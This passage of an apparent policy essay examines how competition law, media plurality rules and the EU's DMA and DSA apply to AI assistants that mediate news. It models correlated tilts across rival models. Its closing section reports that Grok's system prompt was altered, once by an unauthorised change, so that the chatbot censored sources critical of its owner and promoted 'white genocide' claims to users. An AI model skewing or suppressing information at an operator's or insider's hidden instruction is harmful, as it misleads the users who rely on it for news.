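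US courts rarely order a company to deal with its competitors, so Google's refusal to supply OpenAI would be hard to challenge on its own. US law also has no settled rule against self-preferencing. If an assistant keeps recommending its operator's own video service, a plaintiff must fit that conduct into one of the other doctrines. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2021 would have changed this. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have made it presumptively illegal for a dominant platform to favour its own products, and the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have stopped a company from owning both a dominant platform and a business whose interests conflict with it. Stucke reads the second bill as barring Google from running both the leading search engine and a model that depends on it. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and Stucke now hopes state legislatures will act.

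### How the Google search remedies treat AI

Mehta set the remedies in September 2025. He barred exclusive default contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and required Google to share some search data. Google can still pay for a default position if the deal isn't exclusive. It also kept Chrome, which the government had wanted it to sell. The ABA Journal reports that the remedies last six years; Google had asked for three and the Justice Department had wanted ten.

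Mehta included Gemini in the ruling because he wanted to stop Google's dominance in search from carrying over into AI. But he also saw chatbots as a threat to Google, which persuaded him to impose milder remedies. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat*, 2025).

Stucke finds this reasoning baffling, since the chatbots expected to displace Google need search results to answer questions about the news. Evidence at trial partly supported both views. Searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots, but Google's US queries rose by 1.5% to 2% after it introduced AI Overviews.

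The data remedy is also limited in practice, because qualified competitors get only a single snapshot of data from Google's index. The snapshot can help a rival work out which pages are worth collecting, but one taken in the spring won't include news of a strike in the autumn. Mehta refused regular updates because he thought they went beyond what was needed to cure Google's illegal conduct. He also declined to ban self-preferencing or retaliation.

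Srinivasan objects that the ruling addresses which assistant answers first but not what it answers. Her proposal, "assistant neutrality", would let users easily reassign the button or wake word, require assistants to disclose the sources they relied on, and give competing assistants access to search indexes on fair commercial terms. She thinks the Federal Trade Commission could pursue this under its power over unfair methods of competition. The proposal is easier to defend because it doesn't tell companies how to rank anything, but a list of sources, like Muse's audit trail, can omit whatever the assistant passed over.

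Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on January 16, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. It argues that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best, and that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal on February 3 (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). They want the appeals court to have Mehta consider harsher remedies (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21. If Google wins outright, the limits on Gemini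 contracts will end along with the other remedies.

A second Google case concerns the software that sells ads on other companies' websites. In 2025 a federal court in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised both the servers publishers use to auction their ad space and the exchange where the auctions run. The government asked the court to break up Google's holdings, and Google replied that this would only speed up the decline of the open web. A breakup might earn publishers more from each visit, but it would do little for a publisher whose readers get the story from an assistant and never visit the site.

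### Why three publishers' suits failed

Publishers have sued Google over that problem. Google uses their articles both to list them in search and to write AI answers, and the publishers say they can't refuse the AI use without losing their search listings. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, claims that AI Overviews cut traffic to its sites by more than a third. Mehta dismissed all three of the main cases before trial.

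The first came from two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle in Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers in Mississippi. In March 2026 Mehta ruled that they had no standing to sue over the search market. Antitrust law compensates a plaintiff only for injuries in the market where competition has suffered. The newspapers argued that they were both suppliers to Google and its customers. Mehta answered that suppliers usually can't sue over a lack of competition further down the supply chain. He also found that the newspapers had bought nothing, because Google doesn't sell places in its ordinary results.

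The newspapers also accused Google of monopolising online news, claiming it had 66% of the market. They reached that figure by counting every visit to Google and YouTube as news reading, including visits to watch old music videos, and by leaving out news apps. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The newspapers had also conceded that starting a news site is fairly easy. Anyone who wants to prove that an assistant dominates news will have the same difficulty measuring its market share.

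The tying claim failed because the newspapers weren't buying a second product and, if anything, Google was "buying" their articles. Mehta also doubted that the arrangement shut out Google's rivals, since Bing and DuckDuckGo can collect the same articles.

A fourth claim challenged Google's purchases of Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and DeepMind in 2014. Mehta ruled that it came too late, because the four-year limit on damages claims normally runs from the purchase. Some courts have considered restarting that period when a company puts what it bought to a new and harmful use, but others are sceptical, and the newspapers didn't persuade Mehta. Operators of personal agents also bought some of their feeds long ago. Meta bought Instagram in 2012, for example, and a plaintiff who argues that Muse has turned it into something new would have to rely on the same disputed theory.

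On September 30 Mehta dismissed the other two suits, from Penske and the education company Chegg. The companies argued that Google had imposed a reciprocal deal in which they supplied content in return for search traffic. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that Mehta answered that publishers had only an expectation of traffic, and "an expectation is not an agreement." Mehta wrote that he had some sympathy for publishers but thought their problem might be one for Congress or regulators.

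At least one argument has not been tried. In *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, Singh (2026) proposes treating Google as a monopsonist, a buyer so dominant that sellers must accept its terms. Google takes articles for two purposes, search indexing and AI, and publishers can't agree to one without the other. They can block other AI companies' crawlers without disappearing from search, and many of those companies have signed licensing deals. The theory fits the facts better than the newspapers' version did because it treats Google as the buyer. Singh thinks government agencies are better equipped than publishers to bring a case of that size.

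### What Europe has ordered Google to do

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for firms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove a new abuse each time. On July 16, 2026, the Commission spelled out two of Google's duties, according to its announcement, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

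The first decision requires Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants free of charge. A user will be able to call her chosen assistant by voice, let it read what is on her screen, and have it order groceries through another app while she does something else. When Google's own services get a new function of these features, outside developers must get it at the same time. Google can't require an assistant to be the phone's default before it can use the features.

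Google may restrict five of the most sensitive features to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. These features include screen automation and access to data that apps store on the phone. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this for restoring discretion that the Commission's April draft had ruled out. The concern is reasonable, since Google would help decide which competitors may match Gemini. As safeguards, the criteria must be objective, independent bodies can also certify apps, and each assessment must end within four weeks.

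The second decision covers search data. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings - Sharing of Google Search data* explains that it was necessary because Google's earlier offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, excluded AI chatbots and had no meaningful uptake. Chatbots that offer search can now get the data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, meet the other eligibility rules and pass an audit. They will receive queries, clicks and rankings at a price based on Google's extra costs. To protect privacy, Google must drop queries with rare terms and place every user in a group of at least 1,000 people who share a location, device type and language.

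| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Set its price and start sharing search data |
| February 1, 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for the five restricted features |
| May 1, 2027 | Publish the final terms and accept applications |
| August 1, 2027 | Open the Android features, in Android 18 |
| August 1, 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

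These are outer limits, and the Commission expects Android users to notice the first changes in July 2027. Rivals will receive the search data at least seven days after each query. They can use it to learn which sites people find useful on a subject, which should improve their grounding, but they will still have to find the latest news themselves. This procedure carries no fines, and the Commission would need to open a separate case if Google falls short.

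Both decisions rest on the designations of Android and Google Search. Gemini is not on the Commission's list of Google's designated services, although the Act has a category for virtual assistants. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* explains that if the Commission designated an agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine, a company controlling both the agent and the operating system would have to show users a screen offering a choice of agents. Without that designation, the company must still let users uninstall a preinstalled agent, unless the phone can't work without it. Gemini's lack of designation matters most for the content of its answers, because the July decisions give competitors a way onto the phone but don't regulate which news or products Gemini puts first.

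The Commission can still use ordinary antitrust law against conduct that these duties do not cover. In December 2025, it opened an antitrust investigation into Meta over new terms that kept rival general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp while Meta AI remained available there. The case is close to a pure refusal to deal, a kind of claim that American courts seldom accept.

Under Britain's own regime, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which allows the regulator to impose tailored rules. The designation covers AI Overviews but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews while staying in ordinary search. The plaintiffs in the American search case had asked Mehta to give publishers a similar choice, but he declined, partly because no publisher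 had testified.

### Whether more rivals would mean more views

All these measures aim to increase rivalry, but the main objection to the monopoly view is that rivalry isn't the same as variety. Critics of Stucke's approach argued two decades ago that antitrust should deal with price and leave editorial competition to bodies such as the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator.

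Stucke replies that American antitrust law already covers more than price. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press and cited the public's need for information from "diverse and antagonistic sources". When the government stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster in 2022, it argued that the merger would have reduced the range of books as well as authors' pay. In 2025 the Justice Department told a court that antitrust law protects competition in the quality of news. These are good precedents for challenging a merger or a boycott that silences someone. They help less against a single company whose assistant gradually gets worse at covering the news, and Stucke concedes that a monopolist can lower its editorial quality on its own without breaking section 2.

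He goes further and argues that more competition can do harm while platforms make money by selling attention to advertisers. In one experiment he cites, researchers gave 742 people a browser extension. For some of them, it hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks. Those people spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day and saw fewer ads, and some of the time they saved went to other platforms such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts therefore loses business to one that doesn't. Stucke concludes that privacy and consumer protection rules should curb behavioural advertising first, and that antitrust can then promote healthier competition.

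The experiment measured feeds, and a company that sells an assistant by subscription doesn't gain in the same way from keeping people angry and scrolling. His warning is more plausible for assistants that sell ads or belong to companies with feeds, though it is still untested.

One of Stucke's remedies could even work against variety. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a shorter version of his argument, says the grounding problem can be solved if Google must give rival models automatic access to its index on fair terms. The rivals would then be better informed, but if they all build their answers from Google's first ten results, a user who switches assistants will keep seeing the same sources. The Commission's rules partly guard against this by forbidding companies to use the shared data to copy Google's results systematically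 and by capping access at five years. Both limits push each company to develop its own ranking.

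## The view that the danger is lost plurality, and what media law can do

Suppose competition law achieves everything its supporters want. Four assistants compete, users can switch in a minute, and no operator overcharges anyone. A third of a country's adults use one of them, Courier, because its news briefings are quick, accurate and free. Courier has never bought a rival, and many of its users get most of their news from it. A competition authority would have no case against it. Someone who cares about media plurality would still object that one company now chooses which events millions of people hear about and whose account comes first.

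In *Who Owns the Answer*, a study of how to measure plurality when software answers people's questions, Dragomir (2026) asks whether citizens encounter enough independent sources to argue about public affairs. A country with a dozen competing news companies could fail that test if the companies all depended on the same politicians.

Even an accurate answer can lack plurality. In one of Dragomir's examples, a user asks what parliament passed yesterday and gets a correct summary that cites only a government press release. A more plural answer would add independent reporting, the opposition's reaction and some expert analysis. Similarly, Courier could give an accurate briefing on a strike that leaves out the union.

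### Opinion power

European media lawyers call the kind of power Courier holds *Meinungsmacht*, or opinion power, a term coined by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Helberger (2020), in *The Political Power of Platforms*, defines it as the media's ability to influence how individuals and the public form opinions. Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, considers this a form of political power in its own right, and the main reason the media have always had heavier public duties than other industries.

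Helberger's article is about social networks. Like a newspaper editor, a platform has an agenda and an audience, but it also has data about each person and tools for directing attention. Platforms also hold what she calls systemic opinion power, the ability to make other players in a democracy depend on them. If Courier became the main route to the public, newspapers would write with its summaries in mind, and a health ministry would need it to publicise a vaccination campaign.

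Helberger gives examples of companies using their reach politically. Google tried to rally its users against new copyright law, and Uber and Airbnb mobilised customers against regulation. Those campaigns were open, so anyone could criticise them. A slight change in how Courier describes a bill on AI companies would be much harder to notice. Her examples show that companies are willing to use their audiences for political ends, but not how many minds the campaigns changed.

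Because opinion power is a capacity, a regulator doesn't have to prove that its holder has swung a vote. That allows early action, but it also makes it hard to say how much opinion power is too much.

### What plurality means

*Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), a background study for the Council of Europe, describes how the European idea of plurality developed. It began as internal pluralism, a range of views within one outlet, typically the public broadcaster. When governments opened the market to private channels, they added external pluralism, competing outlets run by many separate owners.

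In a town on strike, a newspaper close to the employers and another close to the unions would provide plurality between outlets. A broadcaster that interviewed both sides would provide plurality within an outlet. A resident who read only the employers' newspaper would still get only one side, so her exposure diversity, the variety of sources and views she encounters, would be low.

A user who gets nearly all her news from Courier now depends on how much variety one company puts into one briefing, even though both newspapers stay open and plurality between outlets looks unchanged, at least at first. Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Democracy*, warn that a single convincing answer leaves people with no need to look further. Brogi and Albanesi worry about the "audience of one", in which everyone receives a personal stream and little shared public debate is left.

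Courier might also help by showing the union's account to someone who had only ever read the employers' newspaper, which would increase her exposure diversity. Brogi and Albanesi, drawing on a 2018 paper by Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, want designers to pursue exposure diversity alongside clicks and time spent. The aim is to offer people other perspectives without forcing unwanted material on them.

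People who hold the plurality view disagree about whether that would be enough. A well-designed Courier could satisfy those who take plurality to mean variety of content. The American legal scholar Edwin Baker, whom Helberger and colleagues quote, thought democracy requires spreading control over public debate as widely as practical. On his view, even a balanced Courier is a problem, because its owner could change the balance overnight.

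### What ownership rules count

Most media ownership law predates this problem. It limits how many broadcasting licences a company can hold, how large an audience or circulation it can have, or which outlets it can buy. Courier has no licence, prints nothing and grew without a merger. *Dealing with Opinion Power in the Platform World* concludes that current media concentration law, the traditional tool for preventing dominant opinion power, does not apply to platforms.

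| Rule | What brings it into play | Does it apply to Courier? |
|---|---|---|
| US broadcast ownership limits | Holding broadcast licences | No |
| US antitrust law, as in *Associated Press* | An agreement that shuts out competitors | Only if Courier makes one |
| UK public-interest test | A merger involving news media | Only if Courier merges |
| German television concentration rule | Normally 30% of annual television viewing | No |
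| German rules for media intermediaries | More than a million monthly users in Germany | Probably |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 20 | A device or interface that manages access to programmes | Perhaps in part, from May 2027 |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 22 | A merger affecting media plurality | Only if Courier merges |
| Top tier of the EU's Digital Services Act | A platform or search engine with 45 million monthly EU users | If it is large enough, for web search at least |

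Extending the old limits to assistants would not be simple, because a personalised service can draw on many sources overall while showing each user only a few. Suppose Courier takes a tenth of its stories from each of ten newspapers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one source supplies everything. Courier's overall score is 10 × 10², or 1,000, whether every user gets an even mix of the ten newspapers or only the one that matches her past clicks. Each user's own score, however, is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

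A regulator would therefore need to know what individual users receive. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, calculated the HHI from a sample of answers to UK news questions, but such test questions can't show how a briefing varies with a user's history.

The usual audience figures don't help much either. Dragomir cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults. When a results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits. A newspaper whose reporting reached a million people through summaries might record only a few thousand visits.

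OpenAI has licensing deals with large publishers such as Axel Springer and News Corp, but most local and minority-language outlets have none. If Courier favoured the publishers it had paid, an ownership register would not show it.

### American law and the First Amendment

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces limits on broadcast ownership. In 2004, Congress set the national cap, under which one company's television stations can together reach no more than 39% of households. A separate rule stopped a company from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same area, but the FCC repealed it in 2017 and the Supreme Court let the repeal stand in 2021. The Court has accepted special rules for broadcasters because frequencies are scarce and the government has to license them. That justification doesn't extend to Courier, which uses no broadcast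 frequency.

*Associated Press v. United States*, the 1945 case that Stucke relies on, applies beyond broadcasting. The Associated Press was a news agency owned by its member newspapers, and its by-laws let members make it hard for local rivals to join. The Supreme Court upheld an order against those by-laws. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution guarantees the freedom to publish but not the "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing."

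The case would be a useful precedent if Courier signed exclusive contracts with every major news agency, so that no rival could summarise their reports. It wouldn't help if Courier alone chose to leave out the union's newspaper.

A law that required Courier to include the union would face a First Amendment challenge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court ruled that the state couldn't dictate what an editor prints, despite detailed evidence that newspaper ownership was becoming concentrated.

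In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to social media. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. She wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law requiring Courier to present both sides of a strike would probably fail for that reason.

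The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses anything when it hands decisions about content to an AI tool. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Courier's owner could reply that it writes instructions about which sources to trust and how to summarise them, so its briefings are more like a newspaper than a feed based on clicks.

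Congress can regulate more freely if it avoids choosing viewpoints. In 1997 the Court narrowly upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, partly because the law protected those stations whatever they broadcast. The government can also require businesses to disclose some facts, as long as the requirement doesn't unduly burden speech. A law that made Courier publish its list of licensed publishers would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that required it to quote particular sources.

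### The British merger test

Britain comes closer to judging opinion power directly. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, ministers can intervene in a media merger to protect accurate news, free expression of opinion and a sufficient plurality of views or owners. Ofcom, the communications regulator, advises on these questions, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates if the minister refers the deal. The test already covered newspapers and broadcasters, and in 2025 the government extended it to online news publications.

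In 2018 the CMA applied the test to 21st Century Fox's bid for full ownership of the broadcaster Sky. It added up the Murdoch family's influence across newspapers, television, radio and online news, and concluded that the deal would give the family too much sway over public opinion and the political agenda. The government was prepared to allow the purchase if Sky News went to another owner, but Comcast outbid Fox.

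A similar inquiry could usefully examine Courier's reach, but it could start only after a merger, such as Courier buying a newspaper group. Because Courier grew by attracting users, ministers can't intervene, even if it reaches more people than the Murdoch titles ever did.

Ofcom must secure a sufficient plurality of television and radio providers, and it regularly reviews the media ownership rules. It measures plurality by which outlets are available, how many people use each, and how much influence each has. Surveys could add Courier to those measurements, but a bad result would not give Ofcom the power to break Courier up or change its briefings. Dragomir thinks Ofcom and the CMA are well placed to gather the evidence, but he sees a risk that British officials will treat AI distribution as a matter of competition and innovation and neglect plurality.

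### Germany's rules for intermediaries

German broadcasting law covers opinion power but measures it by television viewing. The law presumes that a company dominates opinion if its channels have 30% of the annual audience, or 25% if it is also strong in a related media market. In 2006, when Axel Springer wanted to buy the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1, the commission that applies this rule converted the readership of *Bild* and other Springer publications into an equivalent share of viewers. It arrived at a combined share of about 42% and opposed the purchase. German courts later ruled the resulting refusal unlawful. Anyone who wants to express Courier's briefings as a share of television viewing would have to defend a similar conversion.

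Helberger believed that the State Media Treaty of 2020 made Germany the first country to impose media pluralism duties on internet intermediaries. The rules cover media intermediaries, which are services that gather, select and present other people's journalism to the public without combining it into a complete offering of their own. They apply once a service has more than a million monthly users in Germany.

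Courier would easily pass that number. Its owner might plausibly argue that a rewritten briefing is its own product. If that argument failed, Courier would have to publish, in plain language, its main criteria for selecting and presenting journalism, the weight of each, and how its algorithms work. A feed that ranks posts by a weighted sum has weights to describe, but a language model's choices come from billions of learned numbers together with written instructions. Courier could therefore comply with a page of generalities from which a reader would learn very little.

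The treaty also forbids an intermediary with great influence over the visibility of journalism from discriminating between outlets. Courier may not systematically depart from its own criteria without good reason, or use criteria that unfairly hold some outlets back. Suppose its criteria favour publishers with a licensing contract, and a local newspaper that can't get one disappears from its briefings. The newspaper would have a plausible complaint to bring to the media authority.

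The user is in a weaker position, because complaints normally come from the outlet that was harmed, and she may not know that anything is missing. Courier could also judge every publisher by the same defensible standard, such as speed, and still quote the same two large newsrooms every day. The ban protects an outlet's fair chance of being selected, but it does not guarantee variety for the reader.

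### The European Media Freedom Act

European governments have a firmer legal basis for acting than American ones. Brogi and Albanesi explain that the European Court of Human Rights reads the right to free expression as requiring states to refrain from censorship and to maintain laws that guarantee effective pluralism. The *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) turns part of that duty into common rules for EU member states.

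Article 20 gives people the right to change the default settings on the devices and interfaces they use to reach media services. It takes effect in May 2027, according to informitv, a television industry publication. Digital Policy Alert's *Entry into force with grace period of European Media Freedom Act* notes that the makers of those devices and interfaces will have to build in a way to change the defaults. The obvious case is a television whose home screen puts the manufacturer's chosen streaming service first. If Courier ran on that television and picked the evening's programmes, a user could plausibly demand a different default.

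The right is narrower for news, because it covers services that provide programmes, such as television channels, and much of Courier's briefing comes from written articles. Changing which service opens first also does not change the briefing. A user who moved a public broadcaster to the top of her screen and then asked Courier for the day's news would still get Courier's selection.

Article 22 requires every member state to assess media mergers that could significantly affect plurality and editorial independence. Officials must consider a merger's effect on public opinion and take account of the online environment. Dragomir suggests assessing that environment with data on which assistants people rely on, which publishers they license and which sources they cite. Such data would let a regulator judge the effect of an AI company buying a publisher. The Act also covers mergers involving online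 platforms that give access to media, but a Courier that never merges falls outside Article 22, just as it falls outside British merger rules.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) depend on a service's size, so they can apply without a merger. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

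The provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the law includes harm to media pluralism among those risks, and conclude that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. For Courier, such an assessment could begin by measuring, for example, how often users who ask about a strike see any report that quotes the strikers.

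OpenAI will write the first assessment itself. Independent auditors then check compliance each year, and the Commission can investigate and impose fines. This can take years. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. A plurality case would probably be harder, since an illegal product is easier to identify than a missing point of view.

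Researchers may be able to supply some of the evidence. Those who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this route to examine whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism. Others have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. That right is less useful for studying an assistant than for studying a social network, because most conversations with an assistant are private. Vetted access has also started slowly. PPC Land reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's coordinator had received by the end of 2025.

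The designation may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. The European Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that search users are only part of its European audience. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But they argue that the chat function could still qualify as one of the "related systems" that the law requires OpenAI to assess.

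The duties clearly apply when a user asks ChatGPT what happened in a strike and it searches the web. If she asks why unions strike and the model answers from its training, they apply only if chat is a related system. An agent that summarises the newsletters in her inbox is even less like web search. The Commission says its investigative powers extend to related systems where applicable, so it could interpret the term broadly, but it has not yet said which systems count.

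Other assistants fall outside this designation. The Commission may be able to regulate some of them through platforms it has already designated, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok as part of its supervision of X. A stand-alone assistant with 40 million European users would not have these duties, even if its users relied on it completely.

Where the duties fully apply, the DSA requires the company to assess the effects of its own choices and show its assessment to outsiders. Even then, it sets no minimum number of sources and doesn't specify whom an assistant must quote.

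### Who decides what counts as diverse

Critics of media law see good reason for that restraint. Any rule that demands diverse news needs someone to judge whether the news is diverse, and governments have a stake in that judgment. In 2012 Moldova's broadcasting regulator revoked the licence of NIT, a channel that favoured the opposition Communist Party, after repeated sanctions for one-sided news. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision ten years later. As Brogi and Albanesi explain, the court took into account that the sanctions had been gradual and that the channel could still publish on the internet. An online assistant that was ordered to shut down would not have that option.

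American officials have used the language of diversity too. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised a range of political viewpoints in its programming and an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. The agency had to approve the transfer of broadcast licences, which gave it leverage over news coverage that it could not have regulated directly. If Courier needed a government licence, the government would gain similar leverage over it.

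A government can also influence what a platform shows by cooperating with it. In 2020 Google began showing articles from the German health ministry's website in prominent boxes beside its search results. A Munich court halted the arrangement in 2021 on competition grounds. The ministry's articles may well have been reliable, but the arrangement put a government publication ahead of independent ones on the country's main search engine.

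Helberger, who shares the concern about plurality, argues that laws making platforms responsible for what people say on them also confirm those companies as the governors of public speech. If the law required Courier to balance the news, its owner would have an official role as editor for a third of the country, and a minister who disliked the coverage would know whom to pressure.

Supporters of regulation reply that a rule can govern how an operator makes its choices without dictating which views result. The order against the Associated Press opened up membership and left the agency free to report as it liked. Similarly, Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act lets outlets declare to very large platforms that they are editorially independent and follow recognised standards. Platforms can reject a declaration, and civil society groups can flag doubtful ones. Brogi and Albanesi value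 this arrangement because the state doesn't decide which outlets are genuine. But the arrangement gives platforms some of that power, and it doesn't cover ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine.

Dragomir accepts that a government could use plurality rules to pressure independent media or to favour partisan "trusted sources". He would give the work to an independent body with a published method, a right of appeal and no state list of approved media. That body would regularly ask the main assistants a standard set of questions about courts, elections, local government and other public matters, record which kinds of sources each answer cited, and publish the patterns.

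Even this involves judgement, since someone has to choose the questions and decide which outlets count as local or independent. But those decisions would be public, and people could contest them before anyone used the results. If 80 of Courier's 100 answers about local government cited only the council's own website, the regulator could report that without saying which newspaper Courier should have quoted. It is harder to decide what to do if Courier's owner reads the report and changes nothing. *Media Concentration Law* proposes a "digital media concentration law" that would deal with opinion power over individual citizens, newsrooms and the whole media system. Officials could limit how much of a country's news one assistant may supply without judging any viewpoint, but they would have to stop people from using an assistant they had freely chosen.

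## The view that the danger is shared values, whoever owns the assistant

Suppose officials cap Courier's share of the news, and most of its users move to two rivals. If all three companies' models favour the employer's account of a strike, users will still not get the union's side, even though competition law and media law have both worked as intended.

People who hold this view think rivals protect the public only as far as their models' preferences differ.

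### How much protection a rival gives

Suppose a user gets her news briefing, social feed and evening viewing from mediating AIs. In a balanced selection, half of the items about a strike would favour the union, but each of the three channels tilts that share to either 60% or 40%, with equal probability. These invented figures show how much it matters whether the tilts are independent.

If three independent operators run the channels, their tilts often partly cancel. The average tilt has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 10 ÷ √3, which is about 5.8 points. All three channels lean the same way only a quarter of the time. If one operator with one set of leanings runs all three, they always lean the same way and the average tilt is always 10 points.

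Now suppose three rival companies run the channels, but their models are very similar and their tilts have a correlation of 0.6. Any two channels then lean the same way 80% of the time. The standard deviation of the average is 10 × √((1 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 3), or about 8.6 points. The three companies offer the same protection as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.36, independent operators.

| Who runs the three channels | Typical size of the average tilt | All three lean the same way | Equivalent number of independent operators |
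|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent operators | 5.8 points | 25% of the time | 3 |
| Three operators correlated at 0.6 | 8.6 points | 70% of the time | 1.36 |
| One operator | 10 points | Always | 1 |

Adding more companies hardly helps. If the correlation between them is r, n companies are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones, which can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred companies are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

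The user would also struggle to notice the tilt. In a sample of 100 items from a balanced source, chance typically moves the share by 5 points, so she would have to sort about 100 items on the strike before 60% looked clearly different from 50%. Persuasion experiments address whether a tilt of that size would change her mind.

### Where a model's values come from

The actual correlation between models' preferences depends on how the models acquire them. The first source is the text they learn to predict, and rival companies use much of the same text. If most articles about strikes begin with stranded commuters, each company's model will learn that they usually begin that way.

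Next, people compare the model's answers, and the company uses their ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer raters would prefer. The company then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on open-ended questions, which have no single right answer, using 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. The reward models matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer, or when the answers were about equally good. If raters like two briefings equally but the reward model scores one slightly higher, training pushes the assistant towards that one, so a small quirk in the scoring can shape what millions of users see.

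Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which each company uses to train its own models. Both companies have asked their models for balance on contested political questions. Most users would welcome that, but each company has to decide which questions are contested and which positions deserve to be included. If two companies make the same decisions, their assistants will leave out the same views. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders dispute those decisions.

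Finally, the operator adds instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Training takes weeks or months, but an operator can change these instructions in minutes, so they are the easiest way to make one company's assistant differ from the others.

### Grok's changing instructions

In 2025, xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, several times. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused the company's owner, Elon Musk, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI gave the same explanation after May 14, when Grok began telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even in unrelated conversations. IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that this second change "violated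 xAI's internal policies and core values". Whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

The July change was deliberate. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) reported that the operator had instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. People who used Grok to follow the news were now relying on an assistant whose operator had told it how far to trust the press.

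To measure the effect, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to versions of Grok that they recreated from its old prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

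A few sentences of instructions had therefore changed the political answers of a chatbot built into a major social network. But not every answer moved in the direction Musk seemed to want, which suggests that leanings from training are hard to override with a prompt. The results also complicate the view that sameness is the only danger. Grok's answers became less correlated with those of its competitors, so someone who used both Grok and ChatGPT probably saw more varied answers than before, while someone who used only Grok got the full political shift.

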